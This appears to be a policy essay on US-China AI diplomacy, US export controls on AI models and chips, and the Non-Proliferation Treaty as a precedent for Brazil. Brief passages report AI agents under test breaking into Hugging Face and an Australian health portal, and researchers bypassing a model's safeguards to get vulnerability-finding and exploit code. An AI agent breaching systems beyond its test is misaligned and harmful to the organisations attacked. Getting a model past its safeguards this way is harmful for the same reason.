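Neither government seems to have published a record of a separate November session of the dialogue, and the Shenzhen meeting may have been the promised exchange. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

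### How well the record supports the fear

After three summits, the United States and China have published no detailed standard for building or releasing AI, let alone one for third countries. They have announced no common test and no conditions for foreign buyers, so the official statements from the talks contain nothing for a Brazilian company to comply with.

Trump's attitude makes such a standard less likely. After the Washington summit he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up", since the country was leading by at least a year (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Bessent saw losing the lead as the greatest danger, according to the headline of Seth (2026), *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. Joint testing rules would require each side to show the other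 something about its best models, which Trump said he did not want to do. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

Amir argues that the rules of the next economy are already "being drafted bilaterally". His evidence is that the US Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, and that Beijing then issued guidance that led those firms to hold back. These look more like separate decisions by two governments acting partly against each other than a common rule. Amir is right that Australia had no say in these decisions, but a seat at the AI dialogue would not have given it one.

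Washington could also act on Bessent's remark in May without Beijing's agreement, because it can spread American practices through its own companies and export licences. On 20 November, when he announced joint guardrails, Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he turned that into policy, he would not need China's agreement, and it could harm Brazil's plans to host data centres much sooner than the guardrails would.

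It is still reasonable for middle powers to worry early. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said in September that the notification mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow". He seems to have meant this as praise. But if American and Chinese officials settle on a working definition of a serious incident and use it for two years, a UN body that takes up the subject will probably start from that definition instead of writing its own. The Tribune advises India to help shape the meanings of "incident" and "capability threshold" before the two powers present them to the world as fact. This is good advice for Brazil too, because a definition is easier to change before companies have built their reporting systems around it.

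### Open-weight models and non-state actors

A joint limit on open-weight models would damage Brazil more than any other rule that could plausibly come out of the talks. Neither government has proposed one. The possibility is an inference from the aim Bessent announced in May, to make sure that non-state actors "don't get a hold of" powerful models.

A developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot choose who downloads them. If the two governments agreed to keep every model above a certain level of danger away from criminals, and enforced this strictly, companies in both countries would have to stop publishing such models. Most of the models affected would be Chinese. A Brazilian laboratory could keep what it had already downloaded, but it would have to buy access to anything better.

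The effect on Brazil would then depend on where the governments set the limit. They might forbid publication of any model with a dangerous ability, for example one that could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in banking software. As AI improved, the ban would cover more and more new models, and openly published models would gradually stop improving. Or the governments might restrict only the most capable models of the moment, in which case Brazil would get each one late, after better models had been developed. The second rule would be much easier for Brazil to accept, even though officials could describe both as keeping dangerous models from non-state actors.

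"Non-state actor" would also need a definition. Taken literally, the phrase covers a Brazilian hospital or a private university as well as a ransomware gang. Lawder's report uses the narrower phrase "non-state bad actors", but someone would still have to decide which actors count as bad.

Later remarks by Treasury Secretary Bessent make the inference a little stronger. On 20 November he warned about the rapid increase in foreign models, which he called "predominantly Chinese" and "dangerous", and attributed any AI-based attack to them. That claim was too sweeping, since in July agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. But if he believes it, he has an obvious reason to want fewer Chinese models in circulation. His proposed remedy, however, was to keep American laboratories ahead, not to limit publication.

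There are several arguments against a joint limit on open models. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the United States places no restrictions on its own open models, and that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised their "geostrategic value". China has used open release to get its models adopted at home and abroad. Beijing would therefore see American pressure for a limit as an attempt to hold back a competitor in the name of safety, and MacCarthy and Schonander think it would be a mistake for Washington to try. They want the two countries to work together to make open models safer, since users can modify a published model without the developer's knowledge and nobody can reliably keep the original protections in place.

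Chinese scholars have raised the same concern. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote during the Beijing summit that AI security should not become a catch-all reason to treat open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange as security threats. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan warned that measures in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg interprets the warning as aimed at American chip controls and at rules that would favour a few top models over open ones. None of these people reported that the two governments were discussing a joint limit, but they evidently did not think the idea far-fetched.

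A limit would not necessarily be bad for Brazil on balance. Brazilian banks and hospitals run on the same vulnerable software as those elsewhere, and a criminal group with a strong downloaded model could attack them from anywhere. But defenders use open models too. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when his company tried to use closed American models against the July break-in, the models' safeguards blocked its requests. His team fought the attack with an open model from China. Anyone designing a sensible limit would have to weigh both uses, and Brazil might weigh them differently from a country whose own companies sell closed models.

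### The case for talks between two governments

Very few organisations can build a frontier model, and nearly all of them are in the United States or China. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy think tank, argues that only these two countries have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world towards an effective framework. A Chinese think tank has an interest in saying so, but the narrower point about capacity is hard to dispute, and an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory will most likely be American or Chinese.

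The need for secrecy is another reason to keep the group small. A government that reports an incident may have to reveal a weakness in its own computers or the abilities of an unreleased model. It will tell 193 governments less than it would tell one, and it may not tell even one government much if that government is a rival. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that its survival depends on how well the two sides protect what they learn through it.

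Speed may matter even more. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by another. If an American agent escaped from a test and started shutting down computers at a Chinese electricity company, Chinese officials might have only hours to decide how to respond. Washington could prevent retaliation by calling to say that the agent was American and that nobody had ordered the attack, and to explain how to block it. Brazil would benefit from that call as much as anyone, without having signed or paid for anything. It would gain nothing from making the two governments wait for a universal forum to agree on a definition.

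These arguments are much stronger for emergencies than for standards. Officials don't need to choose a testing method within an hour, and they can discuss most methods without revealing secrets about a particular model. A government could support a private hotline and, without contradicting itself, insist that rules on who may release or buy a model go through a wider body.

How much third countries have to fear also depends on how ambitious the talks become, and American specialists disagree about how ambitious they should be. McGuire has written that one goal should be agreements that constrain China's development of AI somewhat and America's modestly. Triolo has suggested that the two governments define red lines, including on model theft and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals go too far for now. They want regular technical exchanges in which each side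 explains how it tests models and reduces risks, without bargaining or trying to reach a binding treaty or even shared norms. Their model is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, because each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in control and neither made its restraint conditional on the other's.

Brazil has least to fear from MacCarthy and Schonander's version, since it would produce no rule to impose on anyone. They also expect that the exchanges could later grow into a wider network of specialised regulators, as long as the network itself did not regulate. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, proposes extending the nuclear understanding to Britain, France and Russia and then bringing it into the United Nations. Under either plan, other countries could join only after Washington and Beijing had chosen the subjects and written the first draft.

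### What a private channel leaves out

The Tribune objects that the channel "does nothing to verify, standardise or include". It is right about verification. The arrangement relies on each government to report its own problems, and neither has announced a way to check whether the other has withheld anything. A hotline can still be useful without such checks, as the one between Washington and Moscow was. But outsiders cannot know whether the great powers are honouring an arrangement that is supposed to make everyone safer.

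Exclusion also has practical consequences. VOA reports that, some time after the Hugging Face break-in, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government's health data portals. Australia is not on the hotline. Washington would probably warn a close ally such as Australia through other means, but Brazil can be less confident of that. Every country benefits when a warning prevents an accident, but once an accident is under way, the country it hits needs to receive the warning itself.

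Even Chinese experts are uneasy about leaving AI governance to the United States and China. Cai argued that AI governance must include developing countries. She also wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into review and compliance frameworks that the United States had defined alone, an objection Brazil could also raise.

The Tribune also argues that outsiders have a reason to worry less, because competition for markets between Washington and Beijing may limit any collusion and give emerging technological powers such as India some leverage. This might apply to open-weight models. If China agreed to stop publishing the weights of its best models, it would disappoint the countries it is courting through WAICO, its new international organisation for AI, and American companies would gain some of the customers. Beijing has reason to refuse as long as it values those countries'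 goodwill more than what Washington offers in return.

Relying on this rivalry is awkward for a middle power, though, because it also produces the chip restrictions that Amorim complains about, which Washington tightened again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. If he is right, Brazil could face shared rules written by two governments, at least one of which also restricts Brazil's supply of chips. India can bargain against that with its very large market and its membership of the American-led Pax Silica. Brazil has less to bargain with, but it belongs to the G20 and could use the Miami summit to ask that any country affected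 by an incident receive the same warning that the two great powers give each other.

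## American limits on access to models and chips

The United States restricted Brazil's access to advanced AI twice in 2026, without Brazil's consent or any agreement with China. In June it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models. In November it began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. Both measures were *export controls*, national rules that require a licence to send listed goods, software or services abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them.

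### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order included the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

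Reports differ on whether the models were shut off for everyone or only for foreigners, because the order covered foreign nationals but Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

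The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the department's letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

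Neither ground clearly covers a Brazilian accountant who asks a model about taxes. The letter treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. The law firm Mayer Brown called it unprecedented to use these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

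The letter gave no details of the security concern. By Anthropic's account, officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and have it find software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to a range of other models, and all of them completed it, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the order denied Brazilians a capability that was already available from China. Mayer Brown, however, thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave the US government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

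The US government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction, and Anthropic restored that model to a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. In a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a licence for either model. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described this as a fragile truce between the company and the administration. Although Americans and foreigners had lost access at the same time, Mythos 5 was still available only to American organisations, and Anthropic was discussing with the government when its international partners could have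 it.

The suspension probably did Brazil little harm. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it. Some may have had trouble because their software switched automatically to the newest model, a risk that National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) pointed out.

The model came back with a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic had worked with the government to train it. The classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A programmer in Recife now gets those refusals because of a compromise between an American company and the American government. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and hoped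 the collaboration might offer "the beginnings of a template for effective global coordination". Of everything that happened in 2026, this product update comes closest to the roll-out of American practices that Bessent promised in May.

Washington could also limit access to a model without issuing an order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that in the same month it asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A Brazilian customer outside that group had to wait, as it would have under a licence requirement, but had no government order to challenge in court.

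### The chip rule of November

BIS released its chip rule on 16 November, and it took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. It is an *interim final rule*, which applies while the agency is still collecting comments. Anyone may comment until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule covers the powerful chips used to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 and H200, servers that contain these chips, and related software and technology.

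Suppliers now need a licence to send such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, whatever their intended use, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States. BIS can add more countries to the list.

A separate control requires a licence if a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or about 20 other countries, including Russia and Iran. The limit is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, BIS's measure of a chip's power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

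Washington's reason is that Chinese companies had been renting access to advanced chips that they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this to an October 2023 BIS rule, which banned exports of the chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly mention renting. Data centres in Southeast Asia bought the chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear among the world's ten largest importers of AI chips.

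BIS now maintains that some of this business was always illegal. In its view, if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, the chips had been exported for that company. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau wants companies in that position to report themselves.

This history explains why four of the five countries are on the list, but not why Brazil is. The rule attributes "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" to all five, meaning that chips sent there are unusually likely to end up with prohibited users. Brazil may be listed because of the large data centre that TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is Chinese, announced for the state of Ceará in 2025, but this is a guess. Brazil would be entitled to ask what evidence BIS has about Brazil in particular.

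The same rule formally abolished the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers and would have required licences almost everywhere. BIS had never enforced that rule, so in practice Brazilian buyers went from needing no licence to needing one, even though American policy became looser on paper.

BIS has treated the United Arab Emirates (UAE) more generously. In July it approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence, according to its *News and Updates* (2026). The bureau cited the country's military partnership with Washington, and the UAE reaffirmed a commitment to invest in American AI infrastructure. For other buyers there, BIS presumes it will approve applications, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). It reviews Brazilian applications case by case, with no presumption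 in their favour. A country on Washington's list can evidently negotiate better terms, but only through the one-to-one bargaining that Amorim distrusts.

### Two data centres in one city

Suppose a Brazilian-owned data centre in Campinas orders 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Each chip has a total processing performance of about 16,000, so the order adds up to about 16 million.

The supplier must apply to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence, even if the data centre will serve only hospitals. BIS considers the effect on American national security and foreign policy, the quality of Brazil's export controls, and how well Brazil coordinates with the bureau on enforcement. The company buying the chips has very little control over most of these factors, so its government's relationship with BIS may delay the chips or prevent it from getting them at all. Malaysia's trade minister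 said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Another government might do the same to improve its companies' chances of getting chips.

The supplier must also ask how the centre checks its customers and whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them. If one customer is a São Paulo software company with a Chinese investor, for example, the centre may have to find out how much control that investor has. If the centre cannot or will not answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, so no sensible supplier would ship.

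American rules still apply to the chips after they arrive. The supplier must warn the centre that it needs BIS's permission before switching them to a restricted use. The centre could rent up to about 750 of its chips to Chinese companies without triggering the worldwide control, unless its licence set a lower limit. Work for a Chinese company counts even if it comes through an intermediary, such as a Brazilian start-up that rents the chips to train a model for a client in Shanghai. BIS adds together the capacity of connected sites, so splitting the work between two of them does not avoid the control. The licence requirement also covers transfers within Brazil, so the centre would need Washington's permission to sell its used servers to a Brazilian university.

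An American-owned competitor next door orders the same 1,000 chips. Its supplier doesn't need a destination-based licence, but sends BIS a report by the first business day of the following month. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product and its performance, the quantity and the date. The competitor can have its chips running while the Brazilian company is still waiting for an answer.

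The American company is not exempt from the limits on serving Chinese customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the worldwide control has no exception for data centres run by companies with American headquarters. This makes the extra licence for Brazilian owners harder to justify, since the remote access Washington wants to stop is already restricted at both sites. The best defence of the licence is that chips can also be smuggled out. An American parent company has assets and executives within reach of American courts, so BIS can punish it more easily if the chips disappear. That is a reasonable concern, but nationality is a crude measure of honesty, because a large Brazilian bank has to wait for a licence while a careless subsidiary of an American firm does not.

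The rule probably affects who owns Brazil's data centres more than how much computing Brazilians can use. A Brazilian laboratory can still rent chips from the American company in Campinas, and the rule doesn't limit how many. But the profits would go abroad, and the laboratory would depend on a supplier that Washington can give orders to. Even that option might disappear if Trump acted on his remark about data centres abroad.

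While Brazil looks for the alternatives that Amorim promised, its government and data-centre owners can use the comment period to respond. They have no vote, but they can ask questions on the record about the evidence against Brazil and request the kind of approval for named companies that the UAE obtained.

A court might also strike down part of the rule, though perhaps not the part that matters most to Brazil. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear authority over remote computing, because the bureau had lobbied for a bill to provide that authority and Congress has not passed it. Requiring licences for physical shipments is much more conventional. A successful lawsuit might therefore let data centres serve Chinese customers again while the Brazilian company in Campinas still waits for its chips.

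### What one government can do alone

The United States imposed both measures unilaterally, and the chip rule is aimed mainly at Chinese companies. The measures show that a joint US-Chinese standard could reach Brazil through American export law, but not that Washington and Beijing have started to govern AI together.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already uses export licences to set conditions for foreign buyers, which makes supply control less theoretical. Since January 2026 it has considered sales of the H200 chip to China if, among other conditions, the buyer screens its own customers and an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips. BIS could also make compliance with a jointly agreed standard a condition of licences for exports to Brazil.

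BIS can also punish foreign companies that ignore its rules. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty for supplying the Chinese company Huawei without American licences. The goods, about $72 million worth of sensors and automotive software, were made and sold outside the United States, but American law covered them because of how they had been produced. The same principle applies to AI chips, so a covered chip made in Taiwan remains under American rules after a factory in a third country has built it into a server.

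The people who might negotiate a joint standard already know how to use export controls. BIS's announcement of the chip rule described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, also leads the AI talks with China. WilmerHale interprets the announcement's wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

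Control over chips looks much more durable than control over models. The June order cut off American customers too. Members of Congress wrote to Lutnick with questions about it within a week, and Washington withdrew it after 18 days. The chip rule falls mostly on foreigners and exempts American buyers from the new licence, so Brazilian companies can expect fewer allies in Washington. But if AI companies learn to verify nationality quickly, the next order about a model could cut off only foreigners, and it might then last longer.

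### Chinese models and chips as a way out

In June, a Brazilian bank that wanted help finding flaws in its own software could have done without Fable 5. Anthropic's tests suggest that Kimi K2.7 would have done at least the task that alarmed the US government. Moonshot has published the parameters of Kimi models since 2025, so the bank could have kept a copy of one on its own computers.

The tests do not show that Chinese models were equally good in general. Anthropic described the disputed task as routine defensive work that many weaker models could do. It also said that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that the Amazon technique had not unlocked those abilities. An open-weight model is therefore a good substitute for everyday work, but it may not be adequate for defence against an attacker with the best available model.

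A small model can run on an office computer, but a large one that serves thousands of people needs a room full of advanced chips, and the licence rule would apply to the bank again for those. Running a downloaded Chinese model for the bank's own purposes would not seem to count as providing computing to a Chinese company. But the consultancy magazine ThinkSet reports that in May 2025 BIS issued guidance on the potential consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese models, so a cautious lawyer would want to check the details.

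China's chips are a weaker substitute for American technology than its models are. Chinese companies can buy Huawei's Ascend chips at home, yet many rented American chips in Malaysia, a practice the November rule is meant to stop. They probably would not have done so if domestic chips had been good and plentiful enough. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to customers in China. The figure is old, and an official who defends export controls has reason to prefer a low one. But as long as Chinese demand exceeds supply, Brazil will have to compete with Huawei's Chinese customers for chips.

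A buyer of advanced Chinese chips would also take on some legal risk. The May 2025 guidance warned about using them, including specific Ascend models, on the theory that their makers had probably broken American rules to produce them. A Brazilian company with no American business might ignore the warning, but a bank with a New York branch probably would not after what happened to Bosch.

Brazil could not easily escape these limits by designing its own chips, since it would still need a foreign factory to make the most advanced ones. Under the November rule, those factories must generally treat an advanced chip from a Brazilian designer as a controlled AI chip unless the designer has American approval. Brazil has worked around foreign refusals to supply nuclear and rocket technology, but that took many years, and AI chips go out of date within a few years.

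For now, a Brazilian operator's most practical course is probably to apply for American chips, rent some computing capacity while it waits, and keep copies of the best open models on computers it controls. Downloading the models costs little, but the operator has to do it before anyone restricts them.

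## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) together and asked all other states to accept it. The treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, and all other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. Brazil sat on the committee where the two powers presented their drafts. It objected to much of the text and stayed out of the treaty for thirty years. Its foreign minister now cites that period as a warning about AI.

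### Two co-chairmen and their draft

The negotiations took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. Each of the two Cold War alliances had five seats, although France left its seat empty. The other eight went to countries outside both alliances, including Brazil, India and Mexico. The American and Soviet delegates co-chaired the committee, so they presided over the debate on their own proposals.

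American and Soviet officials did much of the early work on the treaty in private. Timerbaev (1999), drawing on archives and his own career as a Soviet diplomat, recounts in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* how an American official gave the Soviet delegate a possible text "on a personal basis" in the summer of 1966, which let both governments disown it. The hardest question was West Germany, because the United States had been considering a NATO nuclear force with shared ownership, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban giving weapons to groups of states as well as to single ones.

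In 1967 the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament agreed to a six-week recess so that the superpowers could consult each other and their allies. More than three months later, according to the committee's records, Brazil's delegate, Antônio Azeredo da Silveira, described its work as still in a "pre-negotiation phase".

On 24 August 1967 the American and Soviet delegations submitted separate but identical drafts with a preamble and eight articles. They left Article III, on inspections, blank because they could not agree on it. The United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters* records that every committee member welcomed the drafts, but only Canada and three Soviet allies supported them without reservations.

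### The bargain

In the final treaty, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. The non-nuclear states promise not to make or receive them. They also accept *safeguards*, which are inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. In return, the non-nuclear states keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and get a promise of negotiations on disarmament.

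Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. The date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so no other country could qualify. France and China got the status without taking part in the talks, and joined the treaty only in 1992. Any amendment needs the approval of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, so any of the five can block a change to the definition.

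A cut-off date made some sense, because a treaty that let each new nuclear power claim the same status would have rewarded countries for building the bomb quickly. But the rule gave states a permanently different legal status depending on whether they had tested a nuclear weapon by the end of 1966, and states that had done so had written the draft.

### Brazil's objections

Brazil judged the drafts against a November 1965 General Assembly resolution that it had sponsored with the committee's seven other non-aligned members. The resolution's five principles included a treaty without loopholes and an "acceptable balance" between the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear powers.

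A week after the August drafts appeared, Azeredo da Silveira called them "one-sided" and "discriminatory". He argued that they bound the countries without nuclear weapons but did nothing about the nuclear powers' growing stockpiles, and complained that they gave non-nuclear states no security assurances. Brazil's amendments included a firm commitment by the nuclear powers to halt the arms race.

Brazil also wanted every country to have the right to develop nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes. Engineers in both superpowers were then studying whether nuclear blasts could dig canals or move earth cheaply, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty would forbid non-nuclear members to build such devices. Brazil pointed to the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and has an article on peaceful explosions. The Wilson Center's *25th Meeting of Non-Aligned Group with Discussion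 on Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (1967) shows Mexico, which had led the work on that treaty, and Brazil defending opposite interpretations of the same articles.

In May 1968 the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told Brazil's foreign minister, José de Magalhães Pinto, that he found it difficult to see how an explosive that could move a mountain differed from one that could remove a city. An official American history of the negotiations, kept secret for decades, records the exchange (U.S. Department of State, 2018). Rusk was right about the technology. India described its first nuclear test, in 1974, as a peaceful explosion, and in 1991 Brazil and Argentina renounced such explosions because nobody could tell a peaceful device from a weapon. Peaceful explosions never brought the expected benefits either, but Brazil could hardly have known that in 1968, when Washington was still spending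 heavily on the idea and talking about a new canal across Central America.

The same history attributes Brazil's stance partly to Magalhães Pinto's wish to exploit the issue at home. This is the opposing side's opinion, but he had given that side some reason for suspicion by telling reporters in 1967 that the bomb became less likely to be used as more countries developed it.

Brazil put its case to the whole UN membership in a note of 5 April 1968. It listed five faults:

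- The draft did not adequately stop the nuclear powers from adding to their own weapons.
- It did not balance the duties of the two groups.
- It contained no tangible commitment to disarm.
- It had no measures to make membership universal.
- It ignored rights under regional treaties, including the right to peaceful explosions that Brazil found in Tlatelolco.

American diplomats replied that the text had changed in nine major ways since August and that waiting for a perfect text would mean failure. They also cited the 1965 resolution against Brazil, because an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions was the kind of loophole it ruled out.

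### Pressure and the vote

The two powers controlled the timetable as well as the draft. In December 1967 the co-chairmen overrode protests from Brazil and India and left the delegations' papers out of the committee's report to the General Assembly, to prevent an early debate there. They presented a revised draft on 18 January 1968 and another on 11 March, four days before the committee expected to adjourn. Brazil's new delegate, João Augusto de Araújo Castro, called the March text an "encouraging improvement" but said governments had not had time to examine it. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Seventy-Ninth Meeting* (1968), Italy's delegate said that the new amendments were only a fraction of those that countries had proposed in the previous two months.

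The United States considered using Brazil's dependence on American cooperation as leverage. After Azeredo da Silveira's speech, the chief American negotiator, William Foster, wanted to cancel talks planned for September 1967 and warn Brazil that attacking the treaty would put nuclear cooperation at risk. The American ambassador in Rio de Janeiro advised against cancelling, and Washington held the talks because it feared that a harsh response would harden Brazil's opposition.

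By May 1968 Washington no longer needed Brazil's signature. Foster's deputy, Adrian Fisher, advised Rusk to tell the Brazilians that they could stay out of the treaty but should not obstruct it. Magalhães Pinto agreed not to campaign against it or propose amendments, though he did not want people at home to accuse him of giving up Brazil's demands.

The UN General Assembly's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) records the vote of 12 June 1968 as 95 in favour, four against and 21 abstentions. Brazil abstained, as did Argentina, India and France. In April, an American survey had found only 48 governments favourable or probably favourable. Late changes to the text accounted for some of the increase. But a French report published by the Wilson Center described these concessions as "more apparent than real" and as a pretext for delegations that were giving in to intense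 American and Soviet pressure. France had its own reasons to dislike the treaty, so the report's assessment should be checked against the drafts.

### What the non-nuclear states gained

| Subject | Drafts of August 1967 | Final text of June 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use (Article IV) | A right to peaceful nuclear energy and to exchange information about it | The same right, plus a duty to facilitate exchanges of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for developing areas |
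| Peaceful explosions (Article V) | A principle in the preamble | An article promising non-nuclear members the benefits at a low price |
| Disarmament (Article VI) | A declaration of intent in the preamble | A duty to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament |
| Regional zones (Article VII) | A mention in the preamble | An article preserving the right to make regional treaties |
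| Review (Article VIII) | One conference after five years | The same conference, with further ones every five years if a majority asks |
| Duration (Article X) | Unlimited | 25 years, then a decision by majority on extending the treaty |

Several of these changes moved a sentence from the preamble, which helps lawyers interpret a treaty but does not normally create duties, into an article. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* credits Mexico with the first draft of the articles on disarmament (Article VI) and regional zones, and finds that Article VI would not have existed without pressure from non-nuclear states. Sweden helped get the words "nuclear disarmament" into that article.

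Article VI is still weak. It has no deadline, and India's delegate, Azim Husain, called it "an imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it". In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that the duty includes concluding the negotiations, but no court has been able to make the nuclear powers do so. Diplomats from non-nuclear states have at least had a legal text to cite for more than half a century, which the August draft would not have given them.

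The treaty's initial 25-year term gave the non-nuclear members more practical leverage. The nuclear powers had to ask them for an extension in 1995, and reaffirmed their disarmament commitments before the members made the treaty permanent. Brazil had complained that 25 years was too long. It still had not joined the treaty in 1995, so it had no vote on the extension.

Mexico did better than Brazil partly because it wanted the treaty to succeed. The Wilson Center's *Memorandum for Presidential Approval* (1968) describes instructions to amend the text to increase support for it and protect Tlatelolco. American officials tried to prevent the Mexican amendments and partly failed, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. Mexican drafting brought two of Brazil's demands, a commitment on disarmament and recognition of regional treaties, into the final text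 in some form. Brazil's opposition may have made Mexico's requests look moderate, but the records do not prove it.

West Germany had more influence than either, although it had no seat on the committee. It and its partners in Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, did not want IAEA inspectors to replace Euratom's own. Washington spent months looking for wording on inspections that both these allies and Moscow could accept, and Moscow would not submit other agreed amendments until that wording was settled. The final article let states make inspection agreements with the IAEA as a group, so Euratom kept its inspection system. Moscow wanted above all to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, and it apparently planned not to ratify the treaty until West Germany had.

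Foster, by contrast, told a Yugoslav diplomat that changing the treaty to satisfy India or Brazil would make it ineffective. Brazil had a seat, a vote and a place on the speakers' list, but the treaty could work without Brazil. This fits Gruber's concept of go-it-alone power, in which an outsider's influence depends on how much the others need it to join.

Rusk claimed that the United States and the Soviet Union could have finished the treaty much sooner if they had not tried to accommodate non-nuclear countries. The Acronym Institute judges that the final text still came largely from bilateral negotiation. Both can be right, because the two powers decided who would have nuclear status and what everyone else would give up, and the other states improved the terms.

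### The freezing of world power

Araújo Castro warned the Americans in May 1968 that Brazil's National Security Council did not want a "technological freeze" for 25 years. As foreign minister in 1963, he had given a UN speech that Vargas, in *Um mundo que também é nosso*, calls the best known in Brazil's diplomatic history. In the early 1970s, as ambassador in Washington, he developed this objection into a theory of international politics.

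He argued that the great powers were using international rules to make the existing distribution of military, economic and technological strength permanent, which he called the "freezing of world power". His main example was the NPT, and he also cited the UN Charter, which gave five states permanent seats on the Security Council. In his view, the treaty used a country's strength as the measure of whether it could be trusted to act responsibly.

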